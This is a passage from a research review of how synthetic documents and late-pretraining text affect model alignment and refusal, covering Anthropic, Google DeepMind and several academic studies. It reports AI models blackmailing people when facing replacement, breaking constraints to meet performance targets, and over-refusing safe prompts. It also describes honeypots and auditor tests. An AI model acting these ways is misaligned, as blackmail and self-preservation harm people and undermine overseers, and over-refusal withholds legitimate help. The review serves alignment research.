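Anthropic has used similar documents to train its Claude models, and Kutasov and colleagues compare them with several kinds of fine-tuning. All of these results are the company's own. The work began after Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs in one scenario. The researchers concluded that this happened mainly because safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned about AI systems in pretraining. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

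The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on examples of a model resisting honeypots, which are contrived situations that tempt a model to misbehave. These honeypots were very similar to the ones in the test. Training on about 30 million tokens of these examples reduced the average misalignment rate over three kinds of honeypot only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

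Kutasov and colleagues report that this training improved the targeted measure but not the results on a held-out automated assessment, which looks for a wider range of bad behaviour. They saw a similar problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on synthetic honeypots. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

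A dataset the researchers call "difficult advice" did improve results on the held-out assessment. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has nothing to gain from misbehaving. This dataset has only 3 million tokens, but it improved the honeypot results as much as the 85-million-token set did, and it gave the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the assessment. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each response to follow the constitution more closely, the honeypot rate was 19%.

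These comparisons concern fine-tuning rather than documents, but they address the same ambiguity. When a response avoids the honeypot, the reason is unclear unless the response also discusses the ethics. Explanations can evidently help when they are in the demonstrations, so an experiment that puts them only in the documents may make the documents look more necessary than they are.

The researchers meant the documents about Claude's constitution to teach those reasons before fine-tuning. Some documents imitate blog posts, academic papers and podcasts, while others discuss the constitution more freely, much as a student might write about a country's constitution. The researchers found both kinds more effective than other styles they tried. They also turned documents into chats in which a user asks the model about its values. Models trained on these chats recalled the constitution less well.

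The fictional stories show AI characters behaving admirably and often narrate their thoughts. Few of the stories involve blackmail, and many are about ordinary but challenging conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 of them (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

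The effect grew with the amount of text. A collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. The smaller collections also had a somewhat different mix of documents, so these figures are good evidence that training on the full collection lowers the blackmail rate, but weaker evidence about which feature of the collection is responsible.

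Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which is some evidence that they had done more than memorise it. But they gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The models may have learned a lot about a character called Claude from the documents without fully adopting that character.

To test whether the effect persists through RL, the researchers applied RL to four versions of a smaller model. One had only generic fine-tuning, another was trained on the constitution documents before the same fine-tuning, and the other two were trained on the documents and then on specially written conversations about harmlessness or Claude's values. The versions that were better aligned at the start kept their lead throughout RL, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing admirable behaviour. The first two versions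 differ only in the documents, so comparing them isolates the documents' effect. But all the RL tasks rewarded harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that the effect would persist through RL on unrelated tasks.

### Target traits for Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to reproduce this approach in Gemini 3 Flash, starting with a short list of traits they wanted the model to have. They used a checkpoint that had been through only the supervised part of post-training. They produced synthetic documents and chats. The documents, written as forum threads, emails and research papers, described a world in which Gemini already had the traits. In the chats, an assistant gave advice in a way that displayed the traits without mentioning the list.

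The team tested whether the traits carried over to four situations unlike these mostly simple conversations:

- The model acts as a therapist for a client with delusions, played by another model that tries to get the delusions confirmed.
- The model can meet a demanding performance target by breaking a constraint.
- The model handles emails and faces a conflict with its goals or a threat to its autonomy, as in the experiments on Claude and Qwen.
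- An auditor model tries over five turns to get the model to violate a particular trait.

Fine-tuning on the chats improved all four results, in some cases only mildly. Training on the documents improved most of them and often added to the benefit of the chats. Measures of general ability stayed roughly level in the final versions. This is a laboratory's report on its own model, and the team presents it as an informal update.

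The documents were much better than the chats at teaching the model to state the traits when asked about important values. But this knowledge came before any change in behaviour, so early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much as Baines and colleagues' model could discuss its charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

The team spent many weeks without getting a positive result from the documents, and training on them often severely damaged the model's abilities. They think it helped to switch to a pretrained checkpoint, which has no chat skills to lose. They also suspect that documents work better when they explain how to weigh traits against each other and when not to apply them. A collection in which every situation calls for a trait may teach the model to display that trait all the time. But they did not test these changes one at a time.

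Synthetic data can also teach unintended habits. In an early version, the chats included many reasonable requests for clarification, and the model learned to ask for clarification even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is. In another test, the team removed chats that began by validating the user's emotions. The share of the model's responses that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, but its score on the delusion test hardly changed. Two branches can therefore differ in habits that an alignment test doesn't measure.

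### Why fictional scenarios gave weaker results

The results from Anthropic and Google DeepMind look much more encouraging than OpenAI's, but they overlap. The largest reductions in misalignment come from tests in which a model faces replacement or a threat to its goals, and OpenAI also found a substantial benefit in its blackmail scenario, which it adapted from the same earlier research. The results differ mainly on whether the benefit extends beyond such tests. Anthropic reports improvements on its broader assessment, whereas the content of OpenAI's documents made no consistent difference in other chats or in agentic tasks.

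The amount of text is unlikely to explain this. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, far more than the 41 million that had a large effect on Qwen2.5.

The documents' content is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI's documents explained what an AI did in a single scenario, but they did not state general principles or connect the behaviour to the model being trained. The Gemini documents were about Gemini, and many of Anthropic's were about Claude. Training on documents about itself might help a model apply their content to its own decisions. Still, Anthropic found that 14 million tokens of stories about other AI characters also reduced misalignment, so naming the model can't be essential. Tice and colleagues' stories about kind AI characters had a much smaller effect on their 6.9B model, perhaps because the model was too small to generalise from them or because the test was different.

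The later training differed at least as much. Li and colleagues followed the documents with demonstrations of the same principles, and Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's post-training did little to encourage the model to use what it had read about AI behaviour. Baines and colleagues' comparison of RL with fine-tuning also suggests that the later training matters. The later training is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it, because Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail even when the only later training was on a generic set of chats.

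The models also differed in size, family and how much misalignment there was to remove. An experiment could separate most of these explanations by starting from one pretrained checkpoint and training branches on constitution documents, fictional scenarios or the same amount of neutral text. One copy of each branch would then train on demonstrations of the principles, and another on only mathematics and code. If the constitution branch did better after both kinds of training, the content of the documents would be the likely reason. If it did better only after the demonstrations, the benefit would depend on what the documents had prepared the model to learn.

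## Six versions of the last 500 million tokens, followed by identical post-training

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six branches of a small model from one checkpoint, each on a different kind of text, then gave them all the same post-training. They measured how often each branch refused harmful requests before and after the last stage of post-training. They wanted to know whether models that look alike after SFT can still respond differently to later training, which would be a latent effect of the earlier text.

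The shared checkpoint comes from OLMo 2 1B, one of the models in the early pronoun experiments, after about 49 billion tokens. The first stage of pretraining alone used 4 trillion tokens, according to the model card for *OLMo 2 0425 1B* from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), so the checkpoint was just over 1% of the way through that stage. Each branch then trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the number the model had already seen. Lu and colleagues call these tokens the final window because they are the last text before SFT.

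| Branch | Text in the final window | Distinct tokens available | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Web pages from FineWeb-Edu | 16.7 billion | Sample |
| DCLM | Web pages chosen with a different filter | 635 million | Sample |
| Normative | Writing about how AI systems should behave and what people value | 396 million | 1.26 passes |
| Safety | Harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of them | 219 million | 2.3 passes |
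| Mathematics | Mathematical web pages | 440 million | 1.14 passes |
| Synthetic education | Model-written educational text | 1.05 billion | Sample |

The web branch is the control. The DCLM branch tests whether a different selection of ordinary web text would have done as well as the safety text, and the mathematics and education branches test whether specialised text on other subjects would have.

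Every branch then had SFT on the same 100,000 examples, some of which show an assistant refusing harmful requests, followed by DPO on 60,000 pairs of responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers repeated the post-training with three random seeds. The seeds vary SFT, DPO and evaluation, so the variation between them doesn't measure how much the results would change if the final window were run again.

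### Why DPO can weaken refusal

In DPO, each training example has a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a less preferred response y⁻. The model starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a frozen second copy serves as a reference. Training tries to increase this margin:

margin = log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)]

π is the probability the model in training assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability the reference model assigns to it. The loss for each pair is −log σ(β × margin), where σ is the logistic function, so the loss falls as the margin grows. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the reference.

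The loss rewards refusal only if the preferred responses include refusals, and there is little reason to expect many in UltraFeedback. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes the dataset's feedback as covering instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and lists safety as a weakness. A model that becomes more likely to answer ordinary prompts helpfully may also become more likely to answer harmful ones.

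### Refusal erosion and protection

Lu and colleagues measured refusal on three sets of harmful prompts: the 520 in AdvBench, a sample of 1,000 from BeaverTails, and the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote XSTest to find models that refuse too much. XSTest also has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, but these don't count towards the refusal rate here. The unsafe prompts are small edits of the safe ones, such as a question about killing a person.

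A program counted a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten phrases like "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This method is crude because a model can apologise and then comply. To check it, the researchers also used WildGuard, a trained model that classifies responses by their meaning. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of responses.

The training data also contained some of the test prompts. The safety text drew on BeaverTails, among other sources, and included 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts. Lu and colleagues removed these 196 from their main results. Only two prompts from AdvBench and three from XSTest overlapped.

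They define two quantities:

refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

protection = erosion of the web branch − erosion of the branch in question

Averaged over the three benchmarks, the refusal rate fell during DPO by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch, so the protection is 8.2 points. The table also includes a model that went straight from the shared checkpoint to SFT, without a final window.

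| Benchmark | Erosion, no final window | Erosion, web | Erosion, safety | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of the prompts and the safety branch 88.2%. Subtracting the erosion during DPO gives final refusal rates of 57.3% and 64.2%. The safety branch went from 1.3 points behind to 6.9 points ahead, a swing of 8.2 points. Someone who compared the two models only after SFT would have found no advantage from the safety text and might reasonably have concluded that it had no effect.

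Further pretraining on web text reduced erosion by 5.6 points compared with the model that had no final window. Using the web branch as the control removes this general benefit. If the control had been the model with no final window, the researchers would have credited the safety text with a 13.8-point reduction.

Repeating the data doesn't explain the losses either. The safety branch went through its small corpus 2.3 times, so Lu and colleagues trained another version on a single pass of 219 million tokens. That version lost 7.9, 30.1 and 35.3 points on the three benchmarks, close to the 7.2, 28.0 and 35.7 that the full safety branch lost in the same rerun.

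They also checked whether DPO had changed the safety branch less. In the one seed they examined, DPO changed the weights by almost the same amount in both branches, about 0.17% of the weights' original size. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the margin grew slightly more in the safety branch. So the safety branch seems to have learned at least as much from DPO while losing less refusal, but these checks don't explain how.

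### How similar the models were after SFT

The case for a latent effect depends on the branches having been alike before DPO. Lu and colleagues describe the other five branches as statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch at that point, because none of the pairwise tests on refusal gave a p-value below 0.05. But with three seeds per branch, such tests can easily miss a real difference, and three of the five p-values were between 0.069 and 0.083. A joint test of all six branches gave F = 3.3, which for six groups of three corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, so there were probably small differences in refusal. They don't weaken the main comparison, because the safety branch had the lower refusal rate of the two branches compared.

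The models' similar capability scores are weaker evidence of similar ability than they seem. Both branches scored about 25% on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on academic subjects. Guessing would give the same score, so MMLU can't show whether one branch is more capable than the other. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, is more informative because both branches scored above 50%.

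A more basic difficulty is that a refusal rate doesn't measure how close each decision was. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Suppose, to simplify, that one model gives refusal a probability of 55% on some prompt and another gives it 95%. Both refuse, so they get the same score. If DPO then lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1 in each model, the probabilities fall to about 31% and 87%, and only the first model starts to comply. Their scores would now differ because of a difference that existed before DPO, even though DPO shifted both models by the same amount.

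This would still be a latent effect, because the tests after SFT did not show it. But it would be much easier to detect than a difference in how the models learn, because researchers could measure the probability of refusal before DPO begins. Lu and colleagues ran a related check on the models' internal activations. They used a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal, and it did not clearly separate the branches. This is some evidence against the idea that the safety branch's refusals were firmer from the start, though a more direct measurement would be better.

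### Which kinds of text protected refusal

The DCLM and mathematics branches had no protection. The normative branch had a little protection on AdvBench and XSTest but lost more refusal than the web branch on BeaverTails, so its overall effect was close to zero.

The normative result rules out the simple explanation that the final window worked by making phrases such as "I cannot help with that" more familiar. Lu and colleagues searched 4,000 documents from each corpus for several groups of keywords and found more explicit refusal language in the normative text than in the safety text. If familiarity explained the effect, the normative branch should have done at least as well as the safety branch.

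The safety text stands out because it combines harmful scenarios with criticism of unsafe answers. The researchers conjecture that refusal is harder to erode when it rests on reasoning about safety, though they call the evidence from keywords correlational. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that documents explaining a rule worked better than documents only stating it. However, the safety text also contains many requests like those in the tests, while the normative text is mostly about principles. Perhaps the model only needed to become familiar with harmful requests so that it could tell them apart from ordinary ones during later training. Training a branch on the same requests and unsafe answers, without the critiques, would help decide between these explanations. If the salience explanation that OpenAI's researchers proposed is right, that branch should be protected too.

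The synthetic education branch fits the researchers' account less well. Its text was not specifically about safety, but it gave strong protection on XSTest, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. After DPO, its overall refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety branch's (p = 0.59), while the other four branches all refused significantly less. Lu and colleagues call this a partial effect, and the safety branch was more consistent across benchmarks, but the result makes it hard to argue that only safety text protects refusal.

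The language model that wrote the educational text may have been trained as an assistant, and its prose may resemble the responses in SFT. The same concern came up with OpenAI's documents, which were also written by other models. Testing this would take one or two more branches trained on model-written text about unrelated subjects.

### The same text in the opposite order

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the safety text had to come last. They trained one branch on 500 million tokens of DCLM text followed by 500 million of safety text, and another on the same two corpora in reverse order. Both branches were trained on the same billion tokens before SFT.

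| Order | Erosion, AdvBench | Erosion, BeaverTails | Erosion, XSTest unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, then safety | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety, then DCLM | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

The branch trained on the safety text last lost 15 points less on average. The branch trained on it first eroded about as much as the ordinary web branch on AdvBench and XSTest, and more on BeaverTails. An equal amount of web text afterward was apparently enough to remove the benefit.

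This control is more convincing than a comparison between different corpora because both branches have the same content and amount of training. It also gives a rough idea of how well the latent effect persists. The protection survives SFT on 100,000 conversations (the researchers measure it only after that stage) but not another 500 million tokens of ordinary pretraining. The two kinds of training differ in length and learning rate as well as content, so it is unclear which difference matters. Varying the amount of web text placed after the safety text would show how quickly the protection fades.

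The result applies to a single block of text late in a short training run. It seems to conflict with other experiments in which data introduced early had the more lasting effect, but those experiments mostly spread the data over a much longer period.

### Reinforcement learning, other preferences and another model

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison between the web and safety branches with several kinds of later training, because a difference that appeared with only one preference dataset would be of limited interest. The last column gives the protection as a share of what the web branch lost.

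| Model | Training after SFT | Refusal lost, web | Refusal lost, safety | Protection | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 25% |
| OLMo 2 1B | DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 25% |
| OLMo 2 1B | RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 | 64% |
| OLMo 2 1B | RL on Countdown arithmetic | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 42% |
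| Pythia 1B | DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 58% |

Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote on which of two model responses is better. The dataset from the site was much smaller than UltraFeedback, with about 160 training steps compared with 469, and refusal fell less in both branches. The safety branch avoided about a quarter of the loss with each dataset, which suggests that the protection was smaller with Chatbot Arena mainly because there was less loss to prevent.

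For RL, the researchers used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The model was rewarded for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers between 1 and 1,000. Accuracy rose from near zero to similar levels in both branches, 59.4% in the web branch and 58.7% in the safety branch. During this training, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, produced the same pattern, with accuracy of about 40% in both branches.

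Arithmetic practice makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, perhaps because every training prompt has an answer and the model is rewarded only for giving it, so it learns to answer whatever it is asked. Larger models don't necessarily behave this way. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics or code. The average harmfulness of the models' responses to unsafe prompts, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by only 0.02.

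Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If the chance that a response earns the reward is statistically independent of whether the response is safe, the policy that best satisfies the RL objective is exactly as safe as the original model. This is because the objective penalises moving away from the original model, and changing how often responses are safe would add to the penalty without increasing the reward. But training may not reach this optimum, and a small model's behaviour on arithmetic may be linked to its behaviour on harmful requests.

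The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one measures refusal and the other measures harm. A model can stop refusing and still give a harmless or useless answer. The Qwen study's average also combines results that differ between models. On BeaverTails, the share of harmful responses fell from 63% to 38% in one version of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, but rose from 10% to 16% in the 32-billion-parameter model. So it is uncertain how much refusal RL would remove from a larger model, and therefore how much loss there would be to prevent.

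In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, by contrast, little of the documents' effect remained after RL. But their RL task trained the same kind of decision the researchers later tested, whereas the reward in the arithmetic experiments was not directly connected to refusal. Perhaps earlier text has more influence on behaviour that RL changes only as a side effect.

The Pythia experiment started from a checkpoint at about 50 billion tokens and used the same final windows and post-training. The protection was larger than in OLMo 2, but the branches were less well matched. After SFT, the safety branch refused 79.6% of prompts and the web branch 84.3%, mostly because of a difference on BeaverTails. Some of the safety branch's smaller erosion could therefore reflect refusals it had never learned and so could not lose. This can't explain the whole result, because the safety branch still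 finished with a higher refusal rate, 69.1% compared with 59.0%. Lu and colleagues sensibly treat the Pythia experiment as supporting evidence.

### Protection at smaller relative doses

The effect was much weaker when the final window was small compared with the training before it. Lu and colleagues varied the window's relative size by starting from later checkpoints with the same 500 million tokens and by shrinking the window at the original checkpoint. The figures below include the overlapping BeaverTails prompts, so the first is 9.1 rather than 8.2.

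| Tokens before the final window | Size of the window | Relative dose | Overall protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 500 million | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 500 million | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 500 million | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |
| 49 billion | 50 million | 0.102% | Clear effect |
| 49 billion | 5 million | 0.010% | Close to zero |

The two series agree fairly well, which supports the researchers' view that relative dose sets the size of the effect. But the result at 504 billion tokens is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. The later checkpoints also differ in more than dose, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the window's size from the effect of its timing.

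One such difference is that the 4-trillion-token model's refusal rate fell much less. After DPO, its web branch still refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts, 70.9% of BeaverTails prompts and 84.7% of unsafe XSTest prompts, an average of about 85%. The average for the web branch from the early checkpoint had fallen to 57%. The safety text had almost no room to improve refusal on AdvBench. It had plenty on the other two benchmarks, but the safety branch ended 1 and 4 points below the web branch on them.

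If the effect depends on relative dose, reproducing it in a fully trained model would take a lot of safety text. A 1% dose after 4 trillion tokens is 40 billion tokens, about 180 times as much as Lu and colleagues had. Ai2 used 50 billion tokens for all of OLMo 2 1B's midtraining, so safety text would take up most of a stage that size. OpenAI's documents, at perhaps 0.006% of the pretraining corpus, were below the lowest dose in the table. A latent effect of this kind would probably have been too small to notice there, even if OpenAI had included training that could bring it out.

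### Refusing harmless requests as well

After DPO, the safety branch refused more harmful prompts than the web branch did, but it also refused more harmless ones, so it had not become better at telling the two apart. Lu and colleagues tested this with two sets of prompts. The hard set from *OR-Bench* (2024) consists of safe prompts that several of the largest or newest models refuse. The companion set has 600 toxic prompts in ten categories, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025).

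In the run that compared the two ways of detecting refusals, the protection was 13.5 points on the safe prompts and 11.3 on the toxic ones. A positive figure on the safe prompts is undesirable, because it means the model kept refusing requests it should have answered. Lu and colleagues still include the safe prompts in their average protection over five benchmarks, which is 9.3 points, or 8.2 with WildGuard. Without the safe prompts, the averages are about 8.3 and 7.1.

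The safety branch did not always over-refuse much more than the web branch. In Pythia, the two branches refused almost the same share of safe prompts (37.7% and 37.8%), although the safety branch refused many more harmful ones. In OLMo 2, the difference on safe prompts was also small with a lower DPO learning rate (51.4% for the safety branch and 50.4% for the web branch). The safe half of XSTest would have been a natural further check, since each of its prompts closely resembles an unsafe one.

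The safety text also slightly reduced capability. The average over four benchmarks was 40.2% after DPO, compared with 41.1% for the web branch. The largest drop, 1.3 points, was on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The gap was already there after SFT, so it came from the final window.

When Lu and colleagues used WildGuard to judge whether the responses were harmful, they found at most a weak difference between the branches, so many of the requests that only the web branch answered did not lead to a harmful answer. A model with a billion parameters and so little training may be unable to give dangerous instructions that would work. For such a model, the refusal rate measures a disposition more than safety, and the researchers use it that way. They also looked for differences in sycophancy and expressed values, but the results changed with the scoring method, and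 they make no claim about either.

Developers who post-train a fully pretrained model may see much less erosion than this experiment produced. For the fully pretrained version of the same model, the model card for Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* lists average safety scores of 93.2 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after RL. These figures aren't directly comparable with the fall from 89.5% to 57.3% in the web branch, because the benchmarks and preference data were different. But the total loss was under 6 points, which leaves far less for a final window of safety text to prevent.

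## Whether data introduced earlier survives later training better

Lu and colleagues found that safety text had to come last, which is what we'd expect if recent data has the most influence. Every training step changes the same weights, so later steps may gradually overwrite what earlier ones stored. But it's also plausible that earlier data survives better. If much of what a model learns builds on what it learned earlier, later training would tend to leave the early learning in place.

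Researchers have tested these predictions by adding the same kind of data at different times. Most of their experiments concern capabilities or subject areas, such as music, chemistry and code, rather than dispositions. Most also compare separate pretraining runs rather than branches.

### Feedback from the start or near the end

In an early experiment on behaviour, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, 2023) tried to train small models to avoid offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code in the training text, and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. They started the model with the "good" marker when generating text, so it could learn from bad text without imitating it.

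Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They used markers either throughout training or only after the first 50% or 90% of it, starting from checkpoints of an ordinary run. The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0011 with markers throughout, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. For personal information, they counted the details detected per character of generated text, which averaged 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth.

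The two models with late markers branch from the ordinary run and saw the same text in the same order, although the researchers restarted the learning-rate schedule. The model with markers throughout comes from a separate run and saw twice as many marked tokens as one branch and about ten times as many as the other. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on the quantity of feedback, so the comparison can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of seeing more marked tokens.

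The experiment by Korbak and colleagues doesn't test whether earlier data survives later training better, because all three models trained on marked text until the end. It suggests that about 300 million tokens of marked text were too few to undo all the habits a model had learned from nearly 3 billion tokens of ordinary text. In the 6.9B study, later documents had a larger immediate effect, but they were also more concentrated, whereas Korbak and colleagues used markers at the same density regardless of when they introduced them.

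### Safety text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. To the text rated as safe, they added harmful web pages rewritten to explain why the material is dangerous, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In one version, they also scattered a special tag through harmful passages. They introduced these interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens and kept them in the mix for the remaining 600, 480 or 240 billion. They trained another model only on safe text.

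The tag allows a decoding method called SafeBeam, which keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Sam and colleagues tested the models with both SafeBeam and ordinary sampling after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after one pass through GSM8K, a harmless set of math problems. The table shows which start made the models least likely to comply with harmful requests.

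| Stage tested | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |

With ordinary sampling, the best point in pretraining to introduce safety text seems to have moved earlier once the models had trained on mathematics. This weakly supports the idea that earlier data lasts better, but in their summary the researchers still favour starting between 20% and 60% of the way through. They suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before it can absorb safety text well. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe after pretraining.

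Sam and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start also meant more safety text, but point out that more of it did not consistently make the models safer. This is a good reply for ordinary sampling, where the model with the most safety text was not the safest. With SafeBeam, quantity would explain the ranking in the table just as well as timing. But quantity would not explain why, even with SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% resisted automatically optimised jailbreaks better than the model that started at 0%.

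The model with interventions from the first step had to be trained in a separate run from the models that began with safe text. The error bars on the safety results capture variation from repeated sampling of the models, so they don't show how much the ranking would change if the researchers trained the models again.

### A benefit that appears only after further training

An experiment on skills gives stronger evidence for early exposure. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on a smaller music dataset, then fine-tuned them on chemistry. They varied how much of the music data they also mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it.

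Post-training continued until the loss on held-out music text stopped improving. At that point, the models had nearly the same loss regardless of how much music their pretraining data contained. After the chemistry fine-tuning, though, the models with more music in pretraining had a lower loss on music. The pattern held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

Mixing music into pretraining also gave a model more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which each model saw the music data only once, with part of it moved from post-training to pretraining. This made the loss on music higher right after post-training but lower after the chemistry fine-tuning, and the final loss was lowest when the data was divided between the two stages. A developer who tested the models only after post-training would have saved all the music data for that stage and ended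 up with a model that forgot more of it during fine-tuning.

Early exposure also helped in three other sequences of datasets, and Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with a billion parameters. Two of the sequences used instruction-following examples as post-training data, which is the closest this experiment comes to a disposition. But the researchers measured only prediction loss, not how the models behaved. The last stage was always supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not hold for DPO or RL.

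Each amount of music in pretraining required a separate run, but chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the trend, which was consistent across five amounts and three dataset sizes. A more important limitation is that "early" here means mixed in throughout pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that music would last if the model saw it only at the beginning.

Feng and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model, a linear network with two layers. In the simplest case, the strength of a feature in such a network is the product of two weights, a and b. If the right strength for the task is β, training reduces the error

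½(ab − β)²

and the gradient for a is (ab − β)b. If both weights are zero, both gradients are also zero, and the feature never develops.

A feature that is useful only for music will stay at zero if there is no music in pretraining. Post-training can then only change features that music shares with other subjects, and the chemistry fine-tuning changes those features again. If music makes up a fraction α of pretraining, the feature has an effective strength of αβ, which can be enough for the network to learn it. Chemistry text doesn't activate this feature, so the chemistry fine-tuning leaves it unchanged.

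This explanation is only suggestive, because real language models are not linear and their features probably don't start at exactly zero. It also predicts that a feature is fully protected only if the later data doesn't activate it. That condition is plausible for music and chemistry, but less so for refusal, since even RL on arithmetic made the models in Lu and colleagues' experiment refuse less.

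### Early and late mixing of specialised data

Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a paper from the company DatologyAI, also mixed specialised data into pretraining, but then fine-tuned the models on the same data. Most of their models had a billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of them from a 300-million-token set of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. Including the specialised data in pretraining lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry, compared with fine-tuning alone.

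The models also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues think this happened because the models had less left to learn about the subject, so fine-tuning changed them less. At 5%, a model saw the music data about 33 times during pretraining, yet it overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model seeing the data for the first time.

Baek and colleagues recommend adding specialised data as early as possible, but one of their results is evidence against this. They took the ordinary model's checkpoint at 180 billion tokens and trained it for another 20 billion tokens, 1% of which were music. With a smaller music set of 30 million tokens, this branch did better after fine-tuning than models that had music in their training data from the start.

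The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because the models given music from the start repeated a small dataset many times. But they also tested a mix with 0.1% music throughout, which contains the same number of music tokens as the branch (200 million), so repetition alone can't explain why the late start did better. The experiment compares a branch with separate full runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

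Liu and colleagues, who proposed the plasticity window, found that the best concentration of specialised data depends on when training on that data starts. A mix with 80% code gave the best results overall when it was introduced early, but did much worse than a mix with 10% code when it was introduced after 105 of the 128 billion training tokens.

They also compared mixing in some code from early in training with switching to pure code late. In the 160-million-parameter model, training on 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards gave a loss of 2.13 on Python after fine-tuning, compared with 2.22 for pure code from 83 billion tokens onwards. The model with the late switch did worse despite seeing roughly twice as much code, about 45 billion tokens against 23 billion. It also did worse on general web text, with a loss of 5.37 compared with 5.08.

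These runs are closer to branches than most of the others because they use the same kind of data and the same schedule until the code is introduced. But the falling learning rate could again explain the results instead.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in training. The benefit for Python appeared soon after code entered the mix, but the benefit for retaining general knowledge became clear only after about 20,000 steps (roughly 42 billion tokens). A researcher who stopped the experiment early could therefore see the Python benefit and miss the effect on forgetting.

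### The claim that models revert to their pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that when an aligned model trains on something new, it tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity.

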